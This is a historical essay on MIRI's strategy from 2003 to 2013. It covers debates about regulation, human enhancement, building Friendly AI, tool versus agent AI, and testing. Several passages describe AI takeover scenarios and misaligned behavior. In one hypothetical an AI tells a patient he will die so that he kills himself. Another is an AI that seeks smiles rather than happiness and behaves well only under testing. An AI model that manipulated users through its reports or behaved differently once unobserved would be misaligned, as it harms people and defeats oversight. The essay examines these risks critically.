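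He was also right that officials can't judge an AI's morality from its design, but that is a poor argument for leaving developers alone. If nobody outside a team can tell a safe design from a deadly one, the public can't tell whether the institute's own design is safe either. This is an equally good argument for stopping all developers. Belief in a hard takeoff also supports restrictions, because they would then have to come before any warning signs.

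Neither man drew that conclusion in 2003. Hibbard named prohibition as one of three possible policies, along with regulation and leaving AI alone, and rejected it as technically impossible and politically unlikely. Yudkowsky's reply did not discuss prohibition. Yet Hibbard had noticed that a project that broke the rules would have to hide its large computers, skilled designers and access to networks. This makes restrictions easier to enforce, because inspectors can look for these without understanding the design. He was less convincing about countries that refused to regulate. He called them "a disturbing problem" and hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing and democracies would learn to work together.

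The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. But he came away thinking the institute's supporters felt contempt for the democratic process and the general public.

### A treaty that would be hard to enforce

The institute gave a different reason for its position in 2010. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) considered a proposal by Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun, for worldwide restrictions on dangerous technologies. They answered that AI would bring such large benefits and competitive advantages that a restrictive global treaty would be "difficult to enforce". Friendly AI therefore remained the institute's main approach. They also recommended research on international cooperation, avoiding an arms race, and simulating human brains as a safer route to machine intelligence.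 The institute said it was too small to do all this itself and hoped to get others started.

How hard a treaty would be to enforce depends on what people need to break it. The 2010 paper suggested that AI was probably mainly a software problem that needed new insights, and reported that most of the field agreed. If so, a few clever people with ordinary computers could break the treaty in secret, and inspectors would have little to look for. If the most dangerous AIs need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, inspectors can count the computers. Others shared the institute's view of hardware, but the institute relied heavily on it.

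The comparison was also incomplete. A treaty that is hard to enforce can still have a better chance of success than a small nonprofit's attempt to solve Friendly AI before anyone else builds an unfriendly one. The paper did not try to estimate either chance, though a short introduction was perhaps not the place to do so. MIRI came to support government restrictions in 2023.

### Making people smarter first

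Human enhancement means raising human intelligence by biological or technical means. In 2004 Wei Dai suggested to the institute that it might do more good by publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and planning for enhancement. He argued more fully in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Wei Dai, 2011) that humans seem at best just barely smart enough to build any superintelligence. In his view, a friendly one must take at least as much intelligence to build, and it would be quite a coincidence if it took exactly the same amount. So people may well be smart enough to build a dangerous AI but not a safe one.

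Wei Dai therefore proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. If something went wrong along the way, the future would probably still reflect some human values.

Yudkowsky (2008) had already explained why he put AI first in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He argued that if AI is much harder than enhancement, enhanced people will arrive first anyway and work on Friendly AI will have done no harm, but if AI is easier, waiting for enhanced people could be fatal. Work on Friendly AI therefore looked like the better choice in almost every case. He did not claim to be sure that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement. If someone found an enhancement technique that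 was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter, he wrote, "I may switch jobs".

This reasoning assumes that an attempt to build Friendly AI can't make things worse. People discussing Wei Dai's 2011 post said it could, by taking money and talent away from enhancement, provoking competitive people into building AI themselves, leaking useful ideas to them, or producing an unfriendly AI by accident. It is also hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one.

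Suppose, using invented numbers, that enhancement has a 20% chance of leading to a good outcome if nobody attempts Friendly AI. An attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding, but it also speeds up rivals and cuts enhancement's chance to 14%. The overall chance of a good outcome then falls from 20% to about 17%. If the attempt cut enhancement's chance only to 19%, the overall chance would rise to about 22%, and Yudkowsky would be right. Nobody in 2011 knew how large these side effects were.

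A serious problem with enhancement was that smarter people might build a dangerous AI sooner. Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, discussed this in September 2013 in a late addition to his series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He expected powerful enhancement techniques to spread widely and speed up science in general, including AI, and he leaned toward thinking that slower progress was safer. He also doubted that Friendly AI required superhuman IQs. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could probably work it out in 50 to 150 years if they tackled the right problems and were not in a race against the easier task of building an unfriendly AI.

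The institute believed it was in that race. Muehlhauser's estimate is a reasonable objection to enhancement but a better argument for delaying AI. Enhancement would also have needed the delay, since a child conceived by embryo selection as soon as Wei Dai's 2011 post appeared would be about 14 now. The positions of both Wei Dai and his critics therefore depended heavily on whether anybody could slow AI down, and the institute had put little work into finding out.

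### Whether the plan was bad even if alignment was easy

MIRI eventually gave up its plan mainly because alignment turned out to be harder than it had hoped. That leaves open a defense of the original decision, since nobody knew at the start how hard alignment would be and it was worth a try in case it was easy. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai rejects this defense and argues that the plan was bad even if alignment was technically easy, for five reasons:

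1. The institute was relying on its own novel or controversial philosophy about what morality is. An error there could ruin the future even if every program worked perfectly.
2. A small team could not be sure that it had found every hidden safety problem. If it was cautious enough to see this, it would never launch the AI and the plan was pointless. If it launched anyway, the plan was reckless.
3. Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
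4. Most of the world would not have trusted such a group if people had known what it was doing. It would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan predictably encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it much harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

The point about hidden problems is particularly strong. Wei Dai compares Friendly AI with cryptography, where researchers publish mathematical proofs that a system is secure and experts worldwide have good reasons to look for mistakes. Even so, some of these systems have turned out years later to be insecure because a proof rested on a false assumption. A team that had to work quickly and in secret could not have had its work checked nearly as well. Another participant objected that careful experts can build fairly secure systems, which is true, but they generally rely on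 decades of open review.

Yudkowsky had meant coherent extrapolated volition to address some of these worries. It referred the moral questions back to humanity, so that the programmers could not simply impose their own views or rule the world themselves. That is a decent safeguard against selfish programmers, but a much weaker one against mistaken programmers, who would still have to define "volition" for the first version and decide when it was ready to run.

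Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who was partly playing devil's advocate, replied that the plan's supporters already thought it was very bad but considered all the others even worse, so a list of its faults does not refute them. In his view powerful AI requires ideas more than computers, and somebody will build it sooner or later. A big international project would probably also improvise its philosophy, overlook hidden problems and put its leaders in a position to seize power.

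Byrnes is right that a bad plan can be the best one available, but Wei Dai had an alternative, which was to delay AI and enhance people in the meantime. Byrnes doubted that enhancement would help, because present-day geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. He thought efforts to delay AI were worthwhile but would only put off the inevitable. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had much the same disagreement about governments and hardware in 2003.

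Byrnes also pointed out that the institute could have tried to build Friendly AI without warning people about AI, or the reverse. If anything it did sped up the race, he thought, it was probably the publicity, which also helped to create the field of alignment. In 2004, Wei Dai had himself asked for more publicity about the dangers. These points weaken the charge that the plan encouraged rivals, but asking others to stop while planning to build an AI oneself is still awkward.

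Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned how firmly the institute had ever held the plan. He pointed to the cautious wording of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He also objected that an early version of Wei Dai's post described an AI that would "take over the world", which Wei Dai changed to a "world-altering" AI. In the ten years or so that Habryka had known MIRI's researchers, their main aims had seemed to be technical progress, a public field of research and better thinking among people with power. But after rereading the old discussions, he was more convinced that there had been a real debate, in which some people argued for simply building the AI and against enhancement. Enhancement now seemed to him much more promising.

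The documents support Wei Dai's view for the years up to 2011. In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, the institute's own project sets a superintelligence in motion, and the video's "Someone is us" is hard to read any other way. Habryka is right that Yudkowsky expressed doubts, but they had little effect on what the institute did. Another participant offered the innocent explanation that a person can seriously work on only one or two things at once. That excuses Yudkowsky better than it excuses an institute that also ran conferences and advised its supporters on strategy.

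### What the institute could have known

The main arguments for a different strategy were available early. Hibbard had made the case for regulation by 2003, and Wei Dai had suggested human enhancement by 2004. The premise of a hard takeoff was also open to question. Goertzel had told the SL4 mailing list how much depended on it, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in 2008 and again, in person, in 2011.

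Much of the evidence came later. In 2003 nobody could observe that the most capable AIs would need huge data centers, or that several companies would stay close together in capability for years. Hibbard had guessed well, but one person's guess was weak evidence at the time. A campaign for regulation would also have had poor prospects, because few voters feared the machines of the time and the institute was struggling to pay one salary.

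It was reasonable for Yudkowsky to study alignment in 2003, and few others were going to. It was much less reasonable to treat regulation as hopeless, or to plan on launching a superintelligence that no outsiders had checked. Both positions required more confidence about hardware, takeoff and his own judgment than the evidence supported. A more cautious institute could have kept its research and put a small part of its effort into finding out how people might delay AI.

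Yudkowsky's opposition to regulation also predated the reason he gave for it in 2003, which was that officials would not understand the designs. He had already opposed it in 2000, when he was in a hurry, and he still opposed it in 2003, when he no longer was. The new reason was partly sound, but he later criticized himself for finding new arguments for old plans in 2001, and he may have been doing the same in 2003.

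Social causes probably played a part in the neglect of enhancement. Wei Dai suspects that many people dropped the idea because they deferred to Yudkowsky, but admits there is no direct evidence for this. Another participant recalled that when they suggested in recent years that someone should fund enhancement, they were told MIRI was surely already working on it. In 2011 Justin Shovelain, a colleague of theirs, showed about two dozen people a draft that argued for putting enhancement first, and most agreed or nearly agreed. Wei Dai can't recall any online discussion of the draft after that.

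## Building a community and a donor base, 2006 to 2012

After Yudkowsky decided not to write code without a theory, the Singularity Institute needed people who could help him find one. On 30 April 2003, he told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He also planned to attract talented people with a book on rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions.

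Money was short too. The previous November, in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky had asked readers to help pay for his own position. He listed "building a Singularity movement" among the things the fellowship had already advanced, so he saw recruiting as part of his job before any large donor appeared.

### A director, a donor and a conference

Tyler Emerson became executive director of the Singularity Institute in March 2004. His skills were in marketing, fundraising and running nonprofits, and the previous year he had publicized a futurist conference at Stanford in a message headed *The World's First Singularity Conference*. According to the institute's May 2004 bulletin, his task was to build "a larger and more cohesive community" with the resources to develop Friendly AI.

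The team that was to build the AI had only two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and the institute called finding more a top priority. Donors gave about $9,000 in March and April, $7,000 of it from Edwin Evans. Five people had promised monthly gifts totaling $280.

Peter Thiel changed the scale of the institute's fundraising. In the drive that ended in February 2006, he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, ten times the target of the 2004 appeal, and he joined the institute's board of advisors that month. Emerson told the life extension blog Fight Aging!, as its post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* records, that Thiel had got involved partly because he admired the institute's goals and "especially" Yudkowsky's work. If so, the institute's ideas helped attract his money, but Emerson was a fundraiser describing his most important donor and had good reason to put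 it that way.

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Emerson told the same blog that a Stanford academic program had organized it and that the institute was only a co-sponsor. The institute then ran the Summit every year in the Bay Area or New York until it sold the conference at the end of 2012. The institute intended the Summit to spread its message, raise money and bring in researchers. By 2011 the Summit was drawing about 1,000 people.

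For several years the Summit cost more than it earned. In *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong member with no ties to the institute worked through its tax filings. Admission was free until 2008, and the 2007 Summit cost $101,577. The Summit first made a surplus in 2010. It's harder to say how many researchers it produced. The institute pointed to three speakers who later did important work on its subject, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. People who agree to speak there are often interested in the subject already, so some of that work might have happened anyway.

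### Teaching people to reason first

Before writing his book on rationality, Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on how people think and where they go wrong. The series began on Overcoming Bias, a blog Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community blog on the same subjects, and he finished the series there that April.

He gave his reason in *Rationality*, one of the essays. The institute had argued for its cause directly for years and got nowhere, so he gave up on that approach and set about creating rationalists. He thought that people find it very hard to grasp large stakes, and that a cause like his needed supporters who reasoned somewhat better than usual. If he taught many people to reason, some would come to support work on AI. He accepted losing others to campaigns for atheism or the legalization of marijuana.

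The method can work even if very few readers join. LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month by 2011. If one in 10,000 of them had become a researcher, that would have been ten people, five times the size of the 2004 team. But many readers learned how to judge arguments from the same man who was making the argument about AI, so their agreement was weaker evidence that the institute was right than agreement from the same number of strangers would have been.

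In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent" and counted local groups in more than 25 places. Supporters also came through a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky began in 2010, in which Harry has been raised to think like a scientist. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through that story.

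The institute hoped its visiting fellows program would turn readers into colleagues. In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara to work on the institute's projects. That December, Salamon (2009) invited more in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. She wanted capable people who cared about preventing human extinction, and welcomed managers, lawyers, web designers and good writers as well as mathematicians. The institute paid for flights, room and board, but offered no other stipend.

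The fellows wrote papers, improved the LessWrong wiki and built a website for forecasting technology. One of them, Peter de Blanc, wrote a mathematical paper on expected utility and was on the research staff by early 2011. Another, a software developer from Sweden, came for five weeks of vacation in 2009, then returned to look for a job nearby, partly to earn money to donate. The program cost about $15,000 a month in early 2011, and staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations.

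The institute had caused part of its own shortage of talent. Several people who replied to Salamon had held back because of a document from around 2002 that set out what the institute required of its programmers. They had concluded that the institute had no use for anyone except donors and geniuses. One reader felt the message was "only the cool kids can play with us". Yudkowsky answered that the document was only about the final programming team and needed updating. He added that Salamon and the people around Michael Vassar, who had become the institute's president that year, could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

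### Paying for an attempt to build AGI

While Yudkowsky was writing his essays, the institute also supported an attempt to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, became the institute's director of research in September 2007. *February 2008 Update* (Emerson, 2008) announced that the institute would sponsor OpenCog, an open-source framework that programmers anywhere could use to develop "beneficial" AGI. Goertzel led the project, and two engineers joined to prepare the first release. Google paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer.

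This was hard to reconcile with the institute's 2004 policy of not starting any project that might endanger humanity until someone had proved that the result would be good for everyone. Emerson addressed the conflict in his announcement. He pointed out that early versions of OpenCog would fall far short of AGI, so the deeper ethical questions would arise only later. He also mentioned a forthcoming paper by Bill Hibbard, who thought a broad community of developers could provide oversight that a small, insular team could not.

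Emerson was right that a weak program poses little danger, but OpenCog's developers aimed to make theirs powerful, and nobody can recall open-source code after publishing it. If they had succeeded, the code would already have been public by the time the safety questions became urgent.

OpenCog survived partly because the institute was less unified than Goertzel's title suggested. Goertzel later wrote that he had directed only its OpenCog research, and that other people had always directed the rest. After Vassar took over from Emerson in 2009, the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus and reduced its support. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

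That decision followed a change in who ran the institute, and no new result about OpenCog's safety seems to have prompted it. By 2004 Yudkowsky had accepted the argument that a carelessly built AGI would be dangerous, and that argument already applied to OpenCog when the institute announced the project in 2008. By February 2011 staff were saying that even publishing ideas generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous. Yet the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a web page from that spring, still listed the design and implementation of AI systems as the main work of a second phase.

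### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel explained his disagreement in an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which is on the website of the think tank IEET. Commenters on his blog had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. The Scary Idea was his name for the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without some proof of its safety will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He complained that nobody had set out the argument clearly, so he reconstructed it himself:

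1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI whose values are only roughly human may soon lose all respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI was provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

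Goertzel found the first point plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed a great deal over history and survived. He expected AI to progress gradually to the level at which a hard takeoff might begin, and saw no way to estimate the chances of one after that. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A proof would need a precise mathematical definition of "friendly", which nobody had, and would depend on current physics, which might turn out to be wrong.

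His reply that values are robust among humans misses part of the institute's concern. Yudkowsky feared that programmers would fail to give an AI human values in the first place, as in his example of the tiny smiley faces.

Goertzel proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their behavior. Scientists would use the results to develop a theory of AGI ethics, and humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Much of this looks good in hindsight, since nobody has proved a powerful AI safe and researchers have learned most of what they know about AI behavior by studying working systems. But there is still no solid theory of AGI ethics, and companies have built more and more powerful systems without waiting for one or for a collective decision.

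The nearest thing to an official answer came over a year later, when Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, debated Goertzel in writing. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) opens with views they shared, including that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel had never denied that AGI might wipe out humanity, but they disagreed about how likely this was and whether people could learn enough from early systems to prevent it.

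### The theft and the 2011 plan

In November 2009 Amy Willey, an intern who had arrived two months earlier, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, equal to nearly a fifth of its $631,794 income that year. The institute pressed criminal charges and eventually recovered some of the money. Willey became chief compliance officer and then chief operating officer.

The board also changed. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis of the tax filings reported that three of the five members were now major recent donors, that the other two were Vassar and Yudkowsky, and that members could check the bank accounts online at any time. This was a sensible response to a theft, but it also gave donors a majority on the board, which oversaw the institute's strategy.

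The strategic plan of August 2011 was part of an effort to make the institute more professional and open. It had three aims:

1. Solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields.
2. Bring in more people, money and other resources.
3. Make the organization work better.

Vassar signed the plan as president, but the LessWrong notice about it, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), gave particular credit to Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. Muehlhauser had started as an intern that April and became executive director in November. Many of the plan's proposals were basic, such as job descriptions, audited accounts and a line of credit for times when the institute had trouble meeting payroll. The institute also wanted another organization to take over its rationality courses, which the Center for Applied Rationality did in 2012.

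Research came first on the list, but if donations stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI. The institute would hire two more full-time researchers only if donations rose by $500,000 a year, which would have roughly doubled its budget.

### Talent, donors and new leaders

The institute's main reason for this strategy was a shortage of people, which it described in its 2003 update and 2004 bulletin, before it received Thiel's money or moved to California. The plan to attract talent by writing about rationality is equally old, so the idea that led to LessWrong could not have come from a large donor. The institute had also asked for an executive director before it found Emerson, so his appointment was a result of the strategy.

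Donors and leaders had more influence on how the institute looked for people. The 2004 bulletin contains no plan for the institute to hold its own annual conference. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped found the Summit after Thiel's first large gift. As Vassar was taking over, he observed that the institute had had little luck telling people that its work was the best thing they could do. He said the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for inventions, had done much better by offering rich people a cool thing to do. Yudkowsky found this persuasive and repeated it to his readers as advice. It is good fundraising advice, but it has no bearing on whether the institute's work would succeed.

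The institute depended heavily on a few rich donors. Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra gave $323,000 between them in 2007. In February 2011 staff told Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the institute had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. According to Karnofsky's (2011) interview notes, $250,000 of this came from Thiel, between a third and a half of the total. There is no sign that he dictated the research, but an institute in that position would have found it hard to drop the activities that its main donors liked.

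Others who knew about the shortage responded differently. Goertzel tried to attract programmers by giving them something to build, and the Future of Humanity Institute hired academics and published in journals. Both were reasonable ways to find talent, so the shortage alone doesn't explain why the Singularity Institute chose conferences and essays. Yudkowsky's gift for popular writing and Emerson's experience in marketing probably explain much of that choice.

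The strategy increased the institute's funding and popularity but took time away from research. In 2004 the institute had described its design for a seed AI as close to completion and had begun to assemble the team to build it. Seven years later its staff told Karnofsky that they were still trying "to lay the basic groundwork" for such a project. Yudkowsky was working on two books about rationality. The staff had no immediate plans for extra money, although they expected to need several million dollars a year once they had the right theory and team.

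## Outside criticism and the turn to mathematics, 2011 to 2016

In June 2010, the charity evaluator GiveWell told its readers that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell 2010). GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky said he might change his mind, and planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit. He interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and afterwards took his doubts to one of its supporters, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn. They spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and then argued by email for six weeks.

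### The argument with Jaan Tallinn

In the exchange, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to make public, Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He expected people to build many powerful but specialized AIs before they built an AGI. One of these, such as a "philosopher AI", might quickly redo everything the institute had done. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He felt like a patient with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if it is too early to find one.

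Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had described the institute's work as trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they imagined, and that the steps they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

Most of the emails were about a kind of AI that Karnofsky modeled on Google Maps. It would work out what the user wanted, predict the results of each possible action from a fixed set of data, score those results and report the best action. Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car, and Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way. He thought it might be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but that such a user would have no interest in the institute's theory of friendliness.

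Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could add a short program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried that action out. His example was a program that kept querying the system for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also thought competition would push owners to let their AIs improve themselves. Karnofsky expected owners to avoid this if it was unsafe, especially if they knew the institute's arguments.

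Karnofsky and Tallinn still disagreed widely at the end about what kind of AGI to expect. Karnofsky thought that if an AGI appeared suddenly, it would very probably be of the Google Maps kind. Tallinn put the chance of this scenario, with no side effects and no misuse to build other kinds of AGI, at less than 10% and probably less than 1%. They disagreed little about timing, and Karnofsky found Tallinn's estimate of at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades reasonable.

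Karnofsky and Tallinn were both partly right. The first AIs with broad abilities mostly answered people's questions, as Karnofsky expected. Companies then connected them to loops much like the one Tallinn described, because AIs are more useful when they can act as well as advise.

### Three objections

Karnofsky published his full criticism on LessWrong in May 2012. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and made three objections to its view of AI:

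1. An AGI built to maximize a "Friendly" goal would still be extraordinarily dangerous.
2. The institute neglected the difference between a tool, which reports the best action it finds, and an agent, which carries it out.
3. The institute's picture of the future was much more specific than it looked, and therefore unlikely.

He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. The institute gave him 13,940, mostly in two essays: Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) and executive director Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012).

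To explain the first objection, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AGI was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%. The mathematical definition of safety might not match what the programmers meant, or what they meant might be disastrous. The AGI might also have a flawed picture of the world, which would show only after it had changed its surroundings. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed for no experiments.

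Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He argued that an AI might work if programmers proved that its goals would survive when it rewrote itself, but was sure to fail without any proofs. He thought most of the difficulty lay in choosing what to prove. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. This was a fair challenge to the 90% figure. But Yudkowsky had no better grounds for expecting the experts to catch everything, and a team needs much stronger grounds to launch a superintelligence than a critic needs to advise against it.

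Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, and said that failing to attempt it was even worse. He therefore thought the first objection was persuasive only if tools offered a safer alternative. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet, which better AI would help people find.

### Why a tool may not be safe

Karnofsky used "tool" to mean the kind of AI he had described to Tallinn. He thought programmers could nearly always separate choosing an action from carrying it out, as they did in almost all existing software. He also thought a tool-AGI could help people solve the problem of friendliness and safely test a goal before giving it to an agent.

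Yudkowsky argued that explaining an action is difficult and risky. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible moves. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers would then want the AI to choose plans that people understand, so it would have to predict how its words would affect its users.

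A commenter had given an example of what might go wrong. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die of it soon. The AI has predicted that he will kill himself on hearing this, which would end the disease at no cost. Although the AI only gives a report, it chooses the report for its effect on the patient.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a very capable planner could be as simple as Google Maps. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such short solutions by ordinary human planning, so an AI that beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. Plenty of software also already acted without human approval, such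 as programs that adjusted cars' fuel mix, moved parts with factory robots and bought shares.

Karnofsky was right that the institute had published almost nothing on tools, and Muehlhauser admitted it. Yudkowsky defended the omission by saying that Ray Kurzweil, Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and many others each had a different "obvious" solution, and the institute could not answer them all first. He also said that deciding whether a tool was safer would require the same specialists he was trying to recruit.

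The discussion below his essay led to a problem he already wanted mathematicians to work on. Karnofsky proposed starting from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan and print it for people to examine, without carrying it out. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's goals can refer only to the data it receives. Programmers could tell it to maximize a signal from a sensor, but they had no way to give it a goal about anything outside the sensor. He wanted a formula for an agent that would pursue a simple external goal, such as making certain moving patterns in a very simple simulated universe, whatever theory it formed about how that universe worked. Nobody had such a formula, even for a computer with unlimited power.

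### Whether the theory would matter

The third objection was that events would probably make the institute's theory irrelevant. Specialized AIs might transform the world first, or making AI more intelligent might also make it friendly. For example, programmers judged the voice assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so making it more intelligent and making it behave well were largely the same task. Karnofsky saw an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

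Muehlhauser replied that the case for concern did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people want, and that early research could improve the odds of a good outcome. He added that the institute's experts would study which research was likely to stay relevant and would not commit to one design.

The institute's broader mission was easier to defend but harder to evaluate. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission called for a more impressive organization, because donors had less to check. Donors can check whether someone has proved a particular theorem, but they have to trust someone who promises to reduce the risk from AI in whatever way works best.

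He was wrong about the relevance of whether an AI has the goals its makers intend. This is now a central question for the companies that build AI, and the helpfulness of their systems in ordinary use has not settled it. But he was largely right about the institute's theoretical work, since those companies make little use of what it produced before 2016.

### Complaints about the organization

Muehlhauser accepted most of the criticism of the institute itself.

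| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's reply in 2012 | What the institute did |
|---|---|---|
| It had not argued its case clearly | Partly true, for lack of time, money and suitable people | Wrote more papers and plainer introductions |
| It lacked impressive endorsements | True, and it had not tried hard to get them | Looked for academic attention through technical work |
| It avoided outside tests of its ability, such as commercial products | Products would distract it from its mission | Made no products |
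| It believed, without good evidence, that its people were unusually rational | They were more rational than most people but had often overestimated themselves | Left training in reasoning to the Center for Applied Rationality |
| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or theory | It had needed supporters and money first | Made research its main work in 2013 |
| It had failed to prevent the theft of 2009 | Its controls were now much better | Merged its bank accounts and had three or four people check them |

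Many of the management reforms came before the essay. In a comment below it, Muehlhauser listed changes since September 2011, including a donor database, monthly progress reports, records of how staff spent their time, and a list of open research problems, which he had compiled in 16 hours. When he became executive director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He thought the main obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a shortage of money, because much of what he did came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits.

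So the May 2012 essay can't have caused most of these reforms, but Karnofsky may still have influenced them. He had already raised the lack of endorsements and outside tests in the February 2011 interview, six months before the institute adopted its strategic plan. Muehlhauser also had his own reasons, since what he saw as an intern had made him uncomfortable asking people to donate.

### The strategy of 2013

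In April 2013, a few months after the institute sold the Summit and became MIRI, Muehlhauser announced that it would now do only research, though it had once also run conferences and taught reasoning. The decision followed about three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI would put less effort into public outreach, and its research would shift from strategy to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

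The previous year Muehlhauser had favored strategy research. His series *AI Risk and Opportunity* asked questions such as how to prevent an arms race in AI, how to deal with governments and how hard a takeoff would be. He explained why he had changed his mind in October 2013, at a meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He gave five reasons:

1. Someone had to start making technical progress, and nobody else was going to.
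2. Some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a Friendly AI.
3. Technical problems attracted more intelligent people, who could then think about strategy as well.
4. Academics took more interest in technical work.
5. Other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute, now did the strategy research and community building.

Yudkowsky said that civilization was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect it to start, so MIRI should "just go do it".

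Karnofsky had complained that the institute did too little research on its central problem, and it now did much more. But he had also called it dangerous to rely on theory that nobody could test, and MIRI's new program relied on such theory even more. He had suggested that the institute test its ability by producing useful commercial inventions, but MIRI chose problems even further from any product.

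The criticism did not lead MIRI to reconsider government restrictions either. In 2012 a commenter on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* asked why managing the risk required building a Friendly AI, when many people thought governments could ban dangerous research. Muehlhauser repeated the institute's old argument that nobody could enforce a ban, because AI research requires only "a few computers". Much of the new strategy's urgency came from that belief.

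### The meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky brought Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, to the October meeting because the three often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also doubted that AI makers had to design it for safety from the ground up to make it safe.

Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialized programs, very different from anything a team would build if it put safety first. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing MIRI's results to whichever project was about to succeed, because a project had to be careful from the start. MIRI's plan therefore required an unusually careful group to finish first, by a route that MIRI thought was slower. Participants in the meeting spent little time on this serious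 weakness.

They spent much longer on testing. Yudkowsky trusted statistics as long as conditions stayed the same. If someone draws 1,000 times from a well-mixed barrel without a failure, the next draw will probably be fine too. But a superintelligence would have options that it never had during testing. In his old example of smiles, which he used again here, an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times may have been aiming at their smiles all along, and it no longer needs to make people happy once it can produce smiles directly.

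Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this was true of an AI's beliefs but not of its values. An AI that believes things fall upward soon makes mistakes it can notice, because, as he put it, "reality bites back", but an AI with the wrong goal pursues it well without making such mistakes. This is a good answer, and it remains one of the main reasons to worry about AIs that perform excellently in tests.

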